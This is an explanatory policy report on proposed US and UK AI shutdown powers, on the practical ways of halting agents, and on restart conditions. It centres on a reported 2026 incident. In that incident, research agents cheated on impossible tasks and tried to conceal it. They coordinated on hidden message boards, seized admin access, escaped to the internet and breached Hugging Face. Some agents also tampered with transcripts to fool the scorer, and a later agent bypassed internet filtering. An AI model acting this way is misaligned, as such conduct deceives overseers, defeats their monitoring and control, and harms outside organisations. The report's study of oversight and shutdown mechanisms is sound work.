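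If the government overcame these objections, it would still have to show that one of the four kinds of incident had occurred. The agents received no shutdown instruction to resist during the attack, and nobody has reported deaths or damage close to $100 million. Concealment fits much better, because the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination. Loss of control also fits better, although OpenAI could argue that the agents were still pursuing the goal it had given them, a good score, by means it had not intended. The bill's examples weaken that defence because they include disobeying instructions and subverting monitors, whatever the goal.

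### Acting before the facts are known

The Secretary could act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Supporters of the bill have described this condition differently. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the government could order a shutdown "when a serious incident occurs", which is close to the text. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Credible risk appears in the text only in connection with the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take, and the bill does not clearly let the Secretary order those measures before an incident.

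The Secretary would have to find that an incident had happened, but would not have to know why. The bill also sets no standard of proof, so a Secretary could act on early evidence and keep the system off while investigators worked out the cause. The bill would therefore allow a halt during an investigation, but not a precautionary halt based on a worrying test result or an intelligence warning.

In July, the Secretary would not have known at first which company to send an order to, or whether its agents were taking a test. The act would have helped a little by letting the Secretary demand documents and testimony. CISA could have ordered the largest developers to search their records for connections to Hugging Face, and OpenAI might then have discovered its role before 20 July.

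An order issued after OpenAI disclosed its role could not have prevented the attack, but it could have forced OpenAI to shut off the research model a few days sooner. It would also have required OpenAI to preserve the evidence more than a month before outside investigators arrived.

The act might have been more useful in May. Agents first misused the Artifactory service during training runs, which may not count as "structured testing". If the message board and internet access that an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 10 June, a month before the attack. But the reporting period starts only when a company becomes aware of a covered incident, and OpenAI could say that its leaders had not yet understood what its staff had seen.

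### Progress in Congress

The bill has support from both parties and from several AI safety groups. It was one of the few bipartisan proposals on AI risk in Congress when it appeared, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though that figure does not measure support for the government's power to use it.

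Neither chamber is known to have voted on the bill. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Alex Sobel's clause

The British proposal began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to update the country's rules on protecting essential networks and extend them to data centres. On 2 June 2026, Sobel told the House of Commons that there was "no big red button" for shutting down a data centre that threatened the country (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

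His amendment had eleven other sponsors, including seven Labour MPs and two Conservatives. The campaign group ControlAI, which supports the US bill, also backed the amendment, as Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported.

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would let the government make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. Even after the bill became law, the power would not exist until ministers wrote those regulations.

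The Secretary of State could use the power only in an "AI security or operational emergency". There would have to be reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of a network covered by the bill had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The clause would apply whether the AI acted autonomously or a person directed it, such as a criminal using it as a tool.

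Sobel said ministers could use the power when things go wrong or when there is sufficient evidence that they will. His clause lets ministers act before a catastrophe, but only if they have reason to believe that a network is already compromised, so evidence that a model could attack the power grid next month would not be enough.

The clause also falls short of its supporters' hopes of stopping superintelligent AI. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said the clause would help if the government believed that somebody was developing such a system on British soil. But it covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, which would normally exclude a laboratory's unreleased model. The clause does require ministers to report every six months on possible causes of emergencies, including superintelligent AI, but these reports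 only give Parliament information.

### Drills, reports and court review

The UK clause would require far more preparation than the US bill. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up secure communication channels with the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence. If ministers believed an operator was committing or about to commit this offence, the regulations could let them close the premises or turn off the systems themselves.

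Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have to report the reasons to Parliament and take steps to arrange a debate in each House. Before a data centre could reopen, its operator would have to report on the incident and put measures in place to prevent another. The US bill has no equivalent of this review.

The High Court could confirm, change or cancel the government's requirements, and it could order compensation. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who supported the clause, told the Commons that any operator who received a shutdown direction would have an immediate right to this review. However, the clause provides for High Court relief only when ministers use their enforcement powers, such as closing premises, and not when they give the original direction. An operator who obeyed could still ask a court for ordinary judicial review, but that seldom leads to compensation.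 The clause therefore protects an operator suspected of breaking the rules better than one who complies promptly.

### The debate in the Commons

MPs debated the clause on 16 June, four days after the US order against Anthropic. Ward cited that order as evidence that even the Trump administration took the danger seriously, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. She argued that a kill switch would cost very little compared with the losses from a major cyberattack, but she gave no estimate for either.

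Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for the bill in the Commons, replied that the bill already gave the government a suitable power. Ministers could direct a regulated organisation to act if its network was compromised or under threat and this created a risk to national security. He said they could, for instance, require it to "cease using and isolate an AI model".

Narayan's power has a lower threshold than Sobel's, because a threat is sufficient and the danger need not be catastrophic. But it works by giving orders to the organisation at risk. This would help if a hospital's own AI system were malfunctioning. If an agent were attacking the hospital from elsewhere, the hospital could disconnect its network, but the agent would keep running and could move on to another target. The bill also regulates data centres, so ministers could give directions to a British one. By Narayan's description,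 though, they would have to show a compromise of the data centre's own network, or a threat of one, and a data centre can run normally while an agent inside it attacks somebody else.

Sobel asked for a meeting with the minister, and his clause never came to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments the Commons voted on that day. All three were on other subjects, and all were defeated. The bill then passed without a vote and moved to the House of Lords.

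### A second attempt in the Lords

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the clause in the Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Their version appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which runs to 26 August. It would put duties directly on companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, such as OpenAI, as well as on data centre operators. People who broke the rules could face up to two years in prison. The duty to notify operators of enforcement action now mistakenly refers to the subsection on prison sentences.

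Clement-Jones described the power as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed it but said the UK's dependence on foreign technology was the other half of the problem. His company would benefit if customers moved to British suppliers, but his point is sound because many of the AI systems that British organisations use run in data centres abroad, which the UK cannot switch off.

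Clement-Jones also proposed letting the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, set safety standards and suspend systems that failed to meet them. The institute could suspend a system when its capabilities posed a material risk to essential networks. It would not have to wait for an incident, so this proposal is better suited to precautionary action than either the US bill or the kill switch clause. The proposal would let the institute suspend a system's deployment, but does not expressly let it suspend development.

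### The government's own amendments

The government has concentrated on adding its own powers. On 24 August, it proposed letting ministers restrict or ban the use of a supplier's products by essential services such as energy companies and hospitals. Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, said this would allow the government to "act before a threat materializes", according to ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. Ministers presented the proposal as protection against suppliers with links to hostile states, but the wording covers any supplier, wherever it is based. Ministers could apparently use it to make British hospitals stop using a particular company's AI agents. They would normally have to consult the hospital and the supplier first, but could skip this for national security reasons, and could require both to keep the order secret.

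Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that, by early September, ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Such powers would be closer to what Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted. The government's AI amendment of 19 October seems more modest. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and would leave the details to later regulations and a consultation with industry.

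According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), what appears to be the same amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would help an investigation, particularly because the leading developers are American, but inspection and testing powers alone would not let the government stop a system.

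The Lords committee examined the bill on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The bill had not become law by late October, when the government was still amending it. Neither House is known to have accepted the kill switch clause.

### How the proposals compare

The table sets the US bill beside Sobel's original clause and the government's August amendment on suppliers.

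| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's clause | UK directions on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred, outside testing | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise a regulated network, creating a catastrophic risk | Using a supplier's products creates, or could create, a national security risk |
| Target | Large AI companies | Data centres and the AI systems they use or deploy | Organisations that use the products |
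| Speed | Immediately after the Secretary's finding | Immediately in an emergency, once regulations exist | Before any incident, usually after consultation |
| Main safeguards | Reconsideration within days, review by an appeals court, report to Congress | Report to Parliament within seven days, High Court relief against enforcement, review before restart | Tests of necessity and proportionality |
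| July breach | Disputed | Very unlikely to apply | Would not have stopped the agents |

Sobel's clause requires less certainty than the US bill but much greater danger. A British minister would need only reasonable grounds to believe there was an emergency, which suits the first hours of an attack, when the facts are unclear. But the July breach, though serious, did not come close to threatening essential services or large numbers of lives. The US bill would let the Secretary respond to a much less harmful event, such as an agent evading a monitor, as long as it had actually happened.

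The US bill also has the better target, because an AI company can stop one model everywhere it runs, while shutting a data centre may cut off many unrelated customers. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel quoting the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity". His clause does let ministers shut down only the AI system, and they would usually have good reason to prefer this. Closing the data centre makes most sense if the developer is abroad, refuses to cooperate or has lost control of the system.

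## Carrying out a halt: where agents can be stopped and which would keep running

An agent depends on other businesses besides its developer and the data centre that houses its model. It may run on a rented cloud server, its requests may pass through a company that filters traffic for websites, and the shop or bank whose site it visits can block it. A government could order any of these businesses to help stop the agent. Which one it chose would determine how fast the agent stopped, who else lost service and what kept running.

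### The developer's servers

If only the developer runs a model, stopping inference is the most complete way to halt it, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to remain able to do so. It can also be quick. In June, Anthropic took two models offline within five hours of the government's letter.

OpenAI took much longer to stop its own research model in July, even though it wanted to. In the first hours of 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, responders shut down six server processes that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. The same day, they blocked ExploitGym from running and cut research workloads off from outside networks. By 23 July, staff reported that everything using the research model's family had shut down, but OpenAI did not end all training and inference on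 the model until 25 July. On 29 July, it found a version it had missed.

The difference probably comes from how the two companies were using their models. Customers reach a product through a few entry points that the company controls, while researchers save many versions of a model and run separate experiments on them. An order to stop a research model would have to cover its copies and closely related versions, and officials would struggle to check that the company had found them all.

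Stopping a model also stops every harmless agent built on it, so a company may prefer to close only the route that agents have misused. OpenAI tried this in early July, when it repaired Artifactory and believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But after OpenAI resumed its tests, agents soon found another route.

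### Accounts and keys

A developer can stop a customer's agent by suspending the customer's account or cancelling the key (a secret code) that the agent's software presents whenever it calls the model. The agent then fails at its next request. The customer's other agents may stop too, but other customers' agents keep working. This method works against a criminal or careless customer whom the developer can identify. It would not have stopped the July agents, because no customer had launched them.

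Agents also hold keys to other people's systems, and the owners can cancel those keys. After the intrusion, Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and advised its users to replace theirs. Cancelling a key also stops every legitimate program that relies on it until somebody installs a new one. The agent itself keeps running and can use any other keys it has. The July agents had shared their keys with one another, so Hugging Face could not end the threat by shutting out only one of them.

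### Cloud and network companies

A cloud provider can suspend a server within minutes once it knows which one an agent is using, but this also stops everything else the customer runs on that server. In July, Modal could have suspended the customer application that OpenAI's agents had taken over, which would have removed one of their bases. But the model would have kept running at OpenAI. The agents also kept files in an account on a separate storage platform and published results through Hugging Face itself, so no single provider hosted the whole operation.

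If the developer rents the servers that run its model, the cloud provider could in principle shut them down too. Ordering the provider to do so would be a crude substitute for an order to the developer, because the provider may not know which servers run which model. It makes more sense if the developer refuses to cooperate.

Content delivery companies such as Cloudflare stand between websites and their visitors, storing copies of pages close to users and filtering out unwanted traffic. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network, including 36% of the most visited sites, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. In 2025 the company set every new site it serves to block crawlers that collect AI training data, unless the owner chose otherwise. A similar change aimed at agents could take effect very quickly across a large part of the web.

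Such a block would also affect programs it wasn't meant to stop. Weiss and colleagues report that more than a third of the crawler activity Cloudflare sees comes from programs that serve several purposes, such as search, AI training and agents. A site that blocked them could disappear from search results. Agents would still run on private networks, on sites that use no such service, and wherever the filter misclassified them as people.

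### Websites and workplaces

The owner of a website can refuse agents without waiting for a government. Amazon warns unauthorised agents that their continued access breaks its conditions of use, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* reports that the chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab expects a daily report on how often the company has had to block such agents. A refusal works at once and disturbs few other visitors if the site recognises agents correctly, but the agent can still go to other sites.

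An institution can also keep agents off its own network. The US Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees its cybersecurity, lets staff use three AI chat services but has not authorised agent tools such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*. The Senate does not allow AI platforms to access its drives or email independently. The House of Representatives has its own rules and has approved tools from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for particular uses.

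The Senate has an easier task than a public website because it can list the software it allows instead of having to recognise every agent it forbids. It still relies on staff to follow the rules. Senator Bernie Moreno, who has complained about the rules, says his office makes heavy use of an "AI staffer" called Albert. His office did not respond when NPR asked whether Albert complied with them. Critics also point out that, under the restriction, senators are writing rules for tools many of them have never used.

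### Telling agents from people

Cloud companies, network companies and websites can stop only the agents they recognise. The simplest method relies on the agent to identify itself. Browsers and bots normally send the name of their software with each request, and some AI companies also publish the network addresses their bots use. Websites can post instructions for bots in a file called robots.txt. None of this is compulsory, and a program can give a false name.

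Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, makes it much harder for an agent to use a false name. An agent's operator signs part of each request with a secret cryptographic key, and the website checks the signature against the operator's published public key. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) explains that Cloudflare's Signed Agents scheme applies the same idea, so that a site can admit, slow down or refuse each kind of visitor. Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing another protocol, Poppy, through which a personal agent would identify itself and obtain the customer's permission.

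If agents signed their requests, a website could refuse one operator's agents and admit the rest, which would make a narrow halt practical. But only cooperative operators sign their requests, so a block on signed agents would affect only the companies that chose to identify themselves. A site could instead admit signed agents and refuse all other automated visitors, but it would still need a way to recognise the unsigned ones.

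A signature also need not reveal which model an agent runs on. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission to the US government, says that Google's Agent2Agent protocol protects messages between agents but does not let one agent tell who built the other or what model it runs on. If the government halted a single model, websites with no better information could not enforce the order and would depend on the developer to stop inference.

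When an agent does not identify itself, a site must infer what it is from its behaviour. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested this on seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Each agent completed 1,000 trials, divided among booking a flight, shopping and taking part in a forum, on a website built for the study. Fifty-six students did the same tasks. The researchers then trained a program to classify each visitor as a human or one of the seven agents.

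F1, the measure used to score the results, has a maximum of 1 and falls when a program misses visitors of a given type or wrongly adds others to it. The program scored 0.82 using only technical details of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, and 0.9994 using typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

The near-perfect score comes from a test that included only about 110 human sessions, a fifth of the 546 the students produced. Even if the program made no mistakes on those, the true share of people it would misidentify could be almost 3%. The students also came from one university, and Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people.

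Behavioural detection also has a narrower scope. According to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, the signals that reveal an agent come from the software that operates the browser, not from the model's reasoning. An agent that works through a command line, as the July agents often did, produces no mouse movements to measure. To apply an order against one company's agents, a site would also have to work out whose agent it was dealing with. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes research on that harder task, using patterns in network traffic together with behaviour in the browser.

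### How much traffic comes from agents

Cloudflare's public tracker showed in June 2026 that bots made 57.6% of web requests, according to IBM's *The web’s top user?*. That figure covers all bots, including search engine crawlers and programs that copy pages for AI training. Some reports, including SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026), presented almost the same figure as the share of AI agents alone. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the data "a bit messy".

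About half of the traffic observed by the security company HUMAN Security came from machines, but only about 2% came from agents that act for people, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*. The agents' share is probably higher by now. Fortune (2026) reported that HUMAN's annual report found a 7,851% rise in a year in traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms, and HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) recorded a further 27% rise in August.

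Small detection errors matter because people far outnumber agents. In the mix that HUMAN described, about 20 of every 1,000 visits would come from agents and 500 from people. A detector that caught every agent but misidentified 3% of people would block 15 people as well as the 20 agents. That may be tolerable for a shop during an attack, but less so for a hospital or a benefits office.

Most of the agents such a detector caught would be doing something harmless. HUMAN Security found that 77% of the agent traffic it observed was product searches, while 8.8% was on account pages, 5% on login pages and 2.3% at checkout. A halt limited to logins and payments would therefore cover most of the sensitive activity and leave most agent traffic running.

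The traffic is also concentrated in a few products. In May, Comet accounted for 47% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security identified, Atlas for 20.3% and Anthropic's Chrome extension for 18.6%. Orders to three companies could have stopped about 86% of that traffic without requiring websites to recognise agents. These figures exclude agents that HUMAN failed to identify, which might be the ones that worry an investigator most.

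### Agents with the customer's password

Agents that use a person's own login are especially hard to identify. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that several major US banks had detected outside agents in customers' accounts. The customer has usually shared the password, so the bank receives a correct login. If the agent runs on the customer's computer, the request also comes from the customer's usual internet connection, and often from an ordinary browser.

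One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart and to distinguish those a customer had authorised from those that had gone rogue. Such a bank would find it very hard to carry out an emergency order to block only rogue agents. It would have to block every login that looked automated, and might lock out some customers as well. Banks are already making "day after" plans for securing accounts and restoring customers' access quickly.

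Mills told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*) that most of the agents were following their users' instructions, though some had acted without approval, for example by calling a bank with a complaint. The reports, which prompted Sanders's call to pause AI, did not describe agents emptying accounts. David Sacks argued that password sharing may break a bank's terms but is "in no way" a cyberattack. The two do differ, but a bank often cannot tell them apart at login.

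JPMorgan's ban on outside agents that log in as customers has the same weakness, because it can stop only the agents the bank detects. A spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, that the bank refuses such agents "when we detect" them.

Some agents can still read information such as balances from JPMorgan accounts without logging in as the customer. They do this through Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to other services, but they cannot use it to send money or pay bills, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). This access is much easier to halt than access through a customer's login, because the bank could close it without locking customers out of their own accounts.

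Scalable Capital in Germany lets customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The customer must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money, Hong reports. A bank that gives agents a separate access channel can set limits on it and shut it first in an emergency. But agents that still use a customer's password would be as hard to find as before.

### Agents beyond the reach of an order

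Orders to the main AI companies would not stop agents that run on downloaded open-weight models. Software for running agents at home has spread quickly. According to Hayum and colleagues, OpenClaw, which lets an agent keep working for its user with little supervision, became one of the fastest-growing open-source projects soon after it became popular in January 2026. If an agent running at home calls a hosted model, however, the model's developer can still cut off its access.

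Criminals already use open-source agents. Hong cites a September research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, about a campaign in which three such agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations. The attackers took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of the victims. In July the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. A ban could discourage new releases, but it would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

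A foreign provider can switch off its models but may have no reason to obey a US order. The US government could tell American cloud companies, network companies and websites to refuse the provider's agents, but the agents would keep running abroad and could still reach systems outside the United States.

In theory, a developer has the most control over agents inside its own test systems, because it owns the model, the servers and the network. But these agents have no customer account to suspend. While they stay inside, they also don't pass through Cloudflare or visit public websites, so nobody outside the company can see that they need stopping. Outsiders saw OpenAI's agents only after they had got out, and even then saw them as an unidentified attacker.

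### Whom an order could have reached in July

OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended, and OpenAI did not connect the two until the next day. Before then, a government would not have known which company to send a halt order to. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face could not say whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight model.

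If officials had issued a wider order that day, telling all the leading American developers to suspend their customers' agents, a great many people and businesses would have lost service while OpenAI's test agents kept running. Hugging Face's two explanations would have made this mistake more likely, since both involved an outsider using somebody else's model.

Ordering the same developers to suspend their internal hacking tests would have stopped the agents involved in the attack and left commercial products running. It would have ended the ExploitGym runs about three days before agents gained control of a cluster in OpenAI's network. It would also have interrupted the tests that companies use to decide which safeguards a model needs. But officials had little reason to suspect that the attack came from a test. The only public hint was Hugging Face's remark that the attacker's software appeared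 to be based on a security research tool.

Blocking agents at every website would have done less. Hugging Face had expelled the intruders by then, and other sites would have struggled to recognise agents using real users' credentials.

A demand for information might have helped more than any of these halts. According to OpenAI, when the companies compared their findings on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside storage account that the agents used. If Hugging Face had those traces by 16 July, and officials had circulated them to AI developers, OpenAI might have recognised its server days sooner. The government could then have sent OpenAI a narrow order while the agents were still active in its network.

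### Two bills that would make agents easier to find

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, citing the Hugging Face breach. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, to set out how organisations should track agents on their systems. Organisations would keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, and be able to revoke an agent's access at any time, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Representative Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

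With such an inventory, a company that received a halt order could look up which of its agents used the named model. Many companies could not do this today. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do, which would help investigators trace an attack to its source.

NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards, and most organisations would not have to follow them. Federal agencies and their contractors would face stronger requirements when they buy and deploy agents. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which could profit from demand for network security and ways to verify identity online, though that does not make the standards less useful.

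An inventory of agents would have helped only partly in July. OpenAI already knew that its tests were running, but its incident leaders did not know what the agents were doing. Real-time monitoring, which the standards would also cover, is closer to what OpenAI lacked. Hugging Face could not have listed the intruding agents in advance, but a complete inventory of its own agents might have helped it spot activity that did not belong there.

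Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a public register and require large online platforms to admit registered agents on fair terms. He released a draft on 29 June and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role. The bill is mainly a competition and consumer protection measure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that agents would enter platforms through a separate "door", where a platform could impose security requirements and revoke access in appropriate cases.

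The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would run the register and could remove a provider that broke the rules. A one-page summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says the system should be able to "quickly curtail" products that violate consumers' trust. Removal would work much like a halt on one provider's agents across every large platform, while its competitors' agents kept running. NIST would identify standards for checking an agent's identity and registration, and agents would have to keep records that auditors could inspect in real time.

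However, the bill would increase agents' access in normal times. A covered platform could not block all outside agents, as JPMorgan has done, and would have to report refusals to the FTC, which could review them. The register would also do little about open-weight agents whose operators never sign up, or about a developer's internal tests. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, so a bank could still face an unregistered agent with a customer's password.

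## Ending a halt: investigations, restart conditions and lessons from aviation and self-driving cars

Before a halted AI system can safely run again, somebody has to find out what caused the incident, how far it spread, whether the activity has stopped and whether the repair works. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no standard for any of this. OpenAI's experience in July shows why one matters. The company halted its cyber tests, made repairs and restarted them, and the attack on Hugging Face came from the restarted tests.

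### The repair that failed in July

When Artifactory broke down on 4 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They removed a credential that research workloads had shared, blocked the route the agents had used and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. OpenAI says three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed later that day, so the repair may have looked sound.

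OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The first of the agents that Wijk and colleagues later studied had started running about three hours earlier.

OpenAI had correctly identified one cause, a flaw in how Artifactory issued access keys, but it had not dealt with the other, which was that many agents had impossible tasks and kept looking for a way around them. Repeating the original attack is a poor test of a repair because an agent that finds one route closed will try others. OpenAI would have learned more by setting agents to attack the rebuilt system before it resumed the real tests, as it did in September.

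It was also hard to confirm that the activity had stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different model got back into Artifactory with keys that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI then began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, along with its database and storage. Rebuilding was slower than deleting the accounts and programs agents were known to have created, but safer, because nobody could be sure they had found them all.

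The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, argued that after 12 July agents could have set up hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI or sent their own parameters out of the company. He doubted that they had, but said the public evidence did not rule it out. The METR and Redwood investigators could not settle the matter because it was outside their remit.

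### Who could see the evidence

The investigators published their report on 26 August, just over five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role. They had agreed terms with the company on 29 July and planned a two-day visit. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, in mid-August, OpenAI gave them almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, including some they had already seen.

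Wijk and colleagues substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. A government that insisted on an answer by the end of July would have received one based on less than a quarter of the transcripts the team eventually read.

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask the company for data, but they could not search its systems themselves. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and, by its own account, closed it to its researchers too. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, though their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred.

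They also acknowledge that, while drafting, they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

The agreement covered seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and why. It left out how the behaviour had developed in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had spread and whether the planned repairs were adequate. The best independent account of the breach is therefore much more useful for understanding the cause than for judging the repairs. A regulator deciding on a restart would need answers to most of the omitted questions.

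Agents had also interfered with the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, they had replaced some of the commands they ran with different ones, as small experiments in fooling the scorer. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough access to edit it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents made any important changes to the board, but they could not rule it out.

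There was far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to the model. The investigators caught the analysis agents making errors and describing malicious behaviour too charitably. They did not catch the agents lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

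METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with much wider access so they can run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By the time it made that call, METR had recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results.

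It took longer to establish the extent of the problem than to explain the attack. Agents had been improvising message boards since May, but the incidents involving the Australian Medicare portal and US government websites became public only in September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

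A government that refused to lift a halt until it knew the incident's full scope would still have been waiting three months after the disclosure. A more practical rule would require proof that the known activity has stopped and that the repair withstands attack, and would let the wider search continue after the restart.

### What the companies paused

Immediately after the breach came to light, OpenAI began its first pause by stopping its most advanced models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, and staff then decided job by job what could resume, as described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

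OpenAI also spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, a forthcoming model that the company had decided on 7 August might have critical hacking abilities. Each job had to move to a more tightly isolated environment before it could restart, and safety research moved first.

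OpenAI stressed that this was not a pause on all research, training or customer products. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued. A business with an agent built on GPT-5.6 would probably not have noticed any change.

The restart permanently added monitoring that OpenAI estimates uses about a fifth as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Under the new rules, staff are also expected to pause an experiment if an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

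The new arrangements worked badly in their first public test. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of domain name lookups, which turn website names into network addresses. It used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have access to the live internet.

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

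OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. It conceded that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the internet, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reported. This time it published a restart condition, which required staff to confirm that they had closed the gap and to carry out further red-teaming to look for others. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. The company expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, according to Arab News.

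OpenAI resumed work on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the day of the incident, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later and announced it on 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for only about a week.

OpenAI red-teamed its research environment by setting teams of agents to attack it. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. The red-teaming exposed weaknesses that OpenAI fixed before restarting.

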